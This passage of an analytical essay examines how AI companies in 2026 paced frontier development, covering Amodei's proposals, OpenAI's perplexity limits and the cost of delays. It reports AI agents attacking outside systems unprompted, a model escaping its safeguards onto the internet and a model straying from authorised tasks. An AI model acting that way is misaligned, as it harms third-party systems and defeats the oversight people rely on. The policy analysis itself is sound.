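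Yet Anthropic began holding back its most capable model, Mythos, that same month and did not release it until June. Amodei later wrote that this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches recounts. If his own estimate is roughly right, Anthropic gave up its promise to slow down just as it was starting to slow down.

Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI then stopped work several times. In August it suspended, for two weeks, the trial-and-error training that prepares a model for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and onto the internet without permission, according to Business Standard.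 Soon afterwards it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These steps are substantial, but none ended work on more capable models. In November, OpenAI published scores for GPT-6.2 and a later internal model, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

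OpenAI, Anthropic and others also kept releasing advanced models after calling for restraint, according to a Washington Post finding cited in the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for slower progress, to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra. Strictly speaking, these releases don't contradict what Amodei asked for, because he defined pacing as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, and a company can claim to be doing that at almost any speed.

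### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which, he said, a swarm of agents pursued a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

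He also said that he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers would have learned little by studying them for longer. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps. First, external evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

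On 30 November Amodei followed this with five principles for a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the main demands, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes Anthropic's actions in more detail.

| What the law would require | What Anthropic does already, by its own account |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments before a company trains, uses or releases an advanced model | Publishes risk reports |
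| Tests by agencies or licensed organisations, with government power to block unsafe models | Keeps some new models from general release until it can detect misuse better |
| Evaluators inside each company | Has begun working with them |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor | Waits 14 days, with safety work exempt |
| No progress past certain capability thresholds until safety improves to match | Has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

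The tests are a form of audit, and the power to block a model comes close to licensing. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws, which puts him at odds with the White House. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. Even if AI could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow about 26. Anthropic also exempts safety work from its wait, and the company decides which research counts as safety work.

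The bill Anthropic has been lobbying for is weaker. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the government could block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a block, and a federal judge would have to agree. The bill follows a framework Anthropic published in June, so it may simply be out of date. If Anthropic means what Amodei wrote in November, it should ask for a stronger bill.

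Many advocates of caution responded coolly to the essay. Representative Greg Casar, who wants superintelligence banned, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a deal with China.

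Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to align superintelligence. But Amodei's figures support Lifland on China. Amodei wants an extra year or two, yet he says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless export controls widen that gap, the United States could not take that extra time without either letting China catch up or persuading it to slow down too.

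Mowshowitz doubts that even the first step has gone as promised. He reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. On the other side of the debate, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, says Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

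### A yardstick for intelligence

OpenAI's plan starts from a measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on 22 November that companies compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each token, the model assigns a probability *p* to the one that actually comes next. Averaging over a large body of text gives

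log-perplexity = average of −ln *p*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are therefore better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as OpenAI's scores fell. The middle column below converts them, assuming natural logarithms.

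| Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Under 2.3 | Transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | More new abilities expected, of unknown kinds |

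Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none will exceed until they can better understand and monitor their models. This would suit companies in the second version of the example, because each could see the others' progress. He acknowledged that publishing the scores would help OpenAI's competitors, which makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as publicity.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a speed limit, however, because it measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. A limit on perplexity would not have restricted that progress. Scores also depend on the test text and on how a model divides words into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both to compare scores. And nobody predicted which abilities would appear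 at which score, so a limit would have to leave a wide margin.

A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea. They want to limit how much more intelligent than people superintelligence may become, even if it is perfectly aligned, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Before exceeding each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor the model.

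In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) found the same gaps in Pachocki's version. Until OpenAI fills them, its proposal is weaker than even a voluntary pledge, because no company has promised anything specific.

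Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reported in May 2023 that Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had already suggested that companies might collectively agree to limit the growth of AI's capabilities. They had also asked for an international body to inspect and audit advanced systems. No such agreement between companies followed.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Even a well-designed agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would fail if their main competitors ignored it. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, reports that Google DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, supported Amodei's September essay. Google then released its four Gemini 4 models. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google executive, had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process Amodei wants to slow.

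Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay but reinterpreted it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers but would not address the risk from a system that a company used privately to build the next one.

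Meta was the least willing of the five companies to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). When Wang warned of a loss of control in November, he did not promise that Meta would slow down. All five signed the White House Accord, which does not limit the pace of AI development.

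The positions of Google, xAI and Meta matter more than the number of endorsements suggests. Alder needed to be more than two-thirds confident that every rival would pace, and in late 2026 Anthropic could hardly have been that confident that all three would.

### Persuasion, incidents or self-interest

Persuasion by the advocates may have contributed to the companies' change of tone. It can explain why the companies' leaders regard a misbehaving agent as a warning about superintelligence rather than as an ordinary fault, but not why they waited until 2026 to slow down. The leaders had already shared the advocates' fears for years. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, and Altman was asking for international inspections in 2023, yet both built frontier models as fast as they could in the years that followed.

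The incidents explain the timing better. Each of OpenAI's interruptions came after its agents had done something they should not have, and Amodei names the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons. But the incidents don't explain everything. Amodei had already decided in June that voluntary commitments were no longer enough for some risks, and Anthropic promised that month to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches. His other reason, that AI had begun to speed up its own development, may also have concerned him before the break-in. Pressure from employees probably contributed too.

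Sacks and other critics suspect self-interest. Tech Trenches argues that even the November delay suited Anthropic. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. On 26 October it had told investors that the delay was one of the risks of buying its shares. Eleven days after the shares began trading, it presented the same delay to the public as leadership on safety.

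But a false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, so the earlier disclosure is good evidence that Anthropic did postpone something. The length of its warnings is weaker evidence of sincerity. The prospectus has about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business, according to Business Today, but any company preparing to sell shares has a legal motive to mention everything that might go wrong.

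Reed Albergotti, an editor who has spent years judging corporate claims, concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Amodei and his colleagues "aren't faking it". He also quotes Liron Shapira, an advocate of caution, who accepts that their fear of AI is real but thinks it makes matters worse, because everyone else will assume AI must be all right if people so worried about it are willing to build it.

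Altman admits that his new position does not come naturally. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

The incidents best explain when the companies slowed down, and commercial interest best explains why they slowed down so little. Executives who feared extinction and cared nothing for money would presumably have stopped for longer. If money were their only concern, they would have had little reason to interrupt the training of their best models, unless they feared lawsuits or regulation after another break-in. That motive is hard to rule out, and it would produce the same pauses as sincere alarm.

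### What the slowdowns cost

| Slowdown in 2026 | What it held up | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Release of Mythos | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
| OpenAI, August | One kind of training, for two weeks | Unknown |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | "Real", according to OpenAI, which gave no figure |
| OpenAI, October | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown |
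| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Staff time and part of its lead |

Safety and security work takes staff time from other projects. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and compliance, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. Brockman said that a security drive after the Hugging Face break-in had paused a quarter of OpenAI's production engineering projects, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

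The loss of revenue is harder to estimate. Anthropic took in about $630 million a week in the first half of 2026, but it can still sell its current models while the next one is delayed. It loses only the revenue from customers who would have come for the new model or who leave for a better one elsewhere. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay gives up 12% to 23% of a lead over China of six to 12 months. Anthropic also kept smaller-scale research going, which will make up some of the lost time.

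The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock before trading closed.

### Whether progress has slowed

Measurements from both companies show AI progress speeding up. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason.

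OpenAI's perplexity scores also improved much faster in 2026. The company attributes this mostly to years of research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve results from how perplexity was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text. Pachocki expects AI to help produce an "avalanche" of further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

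At that speed, a short delay makes little difference. Suppose Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast as before, and stops for six weeks. In the other 46 weeks of the year, it would make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks, which is 77% more than in a full year at the old rate.

It is too early to see the effect of the November delay in any of these figures. Anthropic was due to begin training the postponed model in January 2027 at the earliest, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then.
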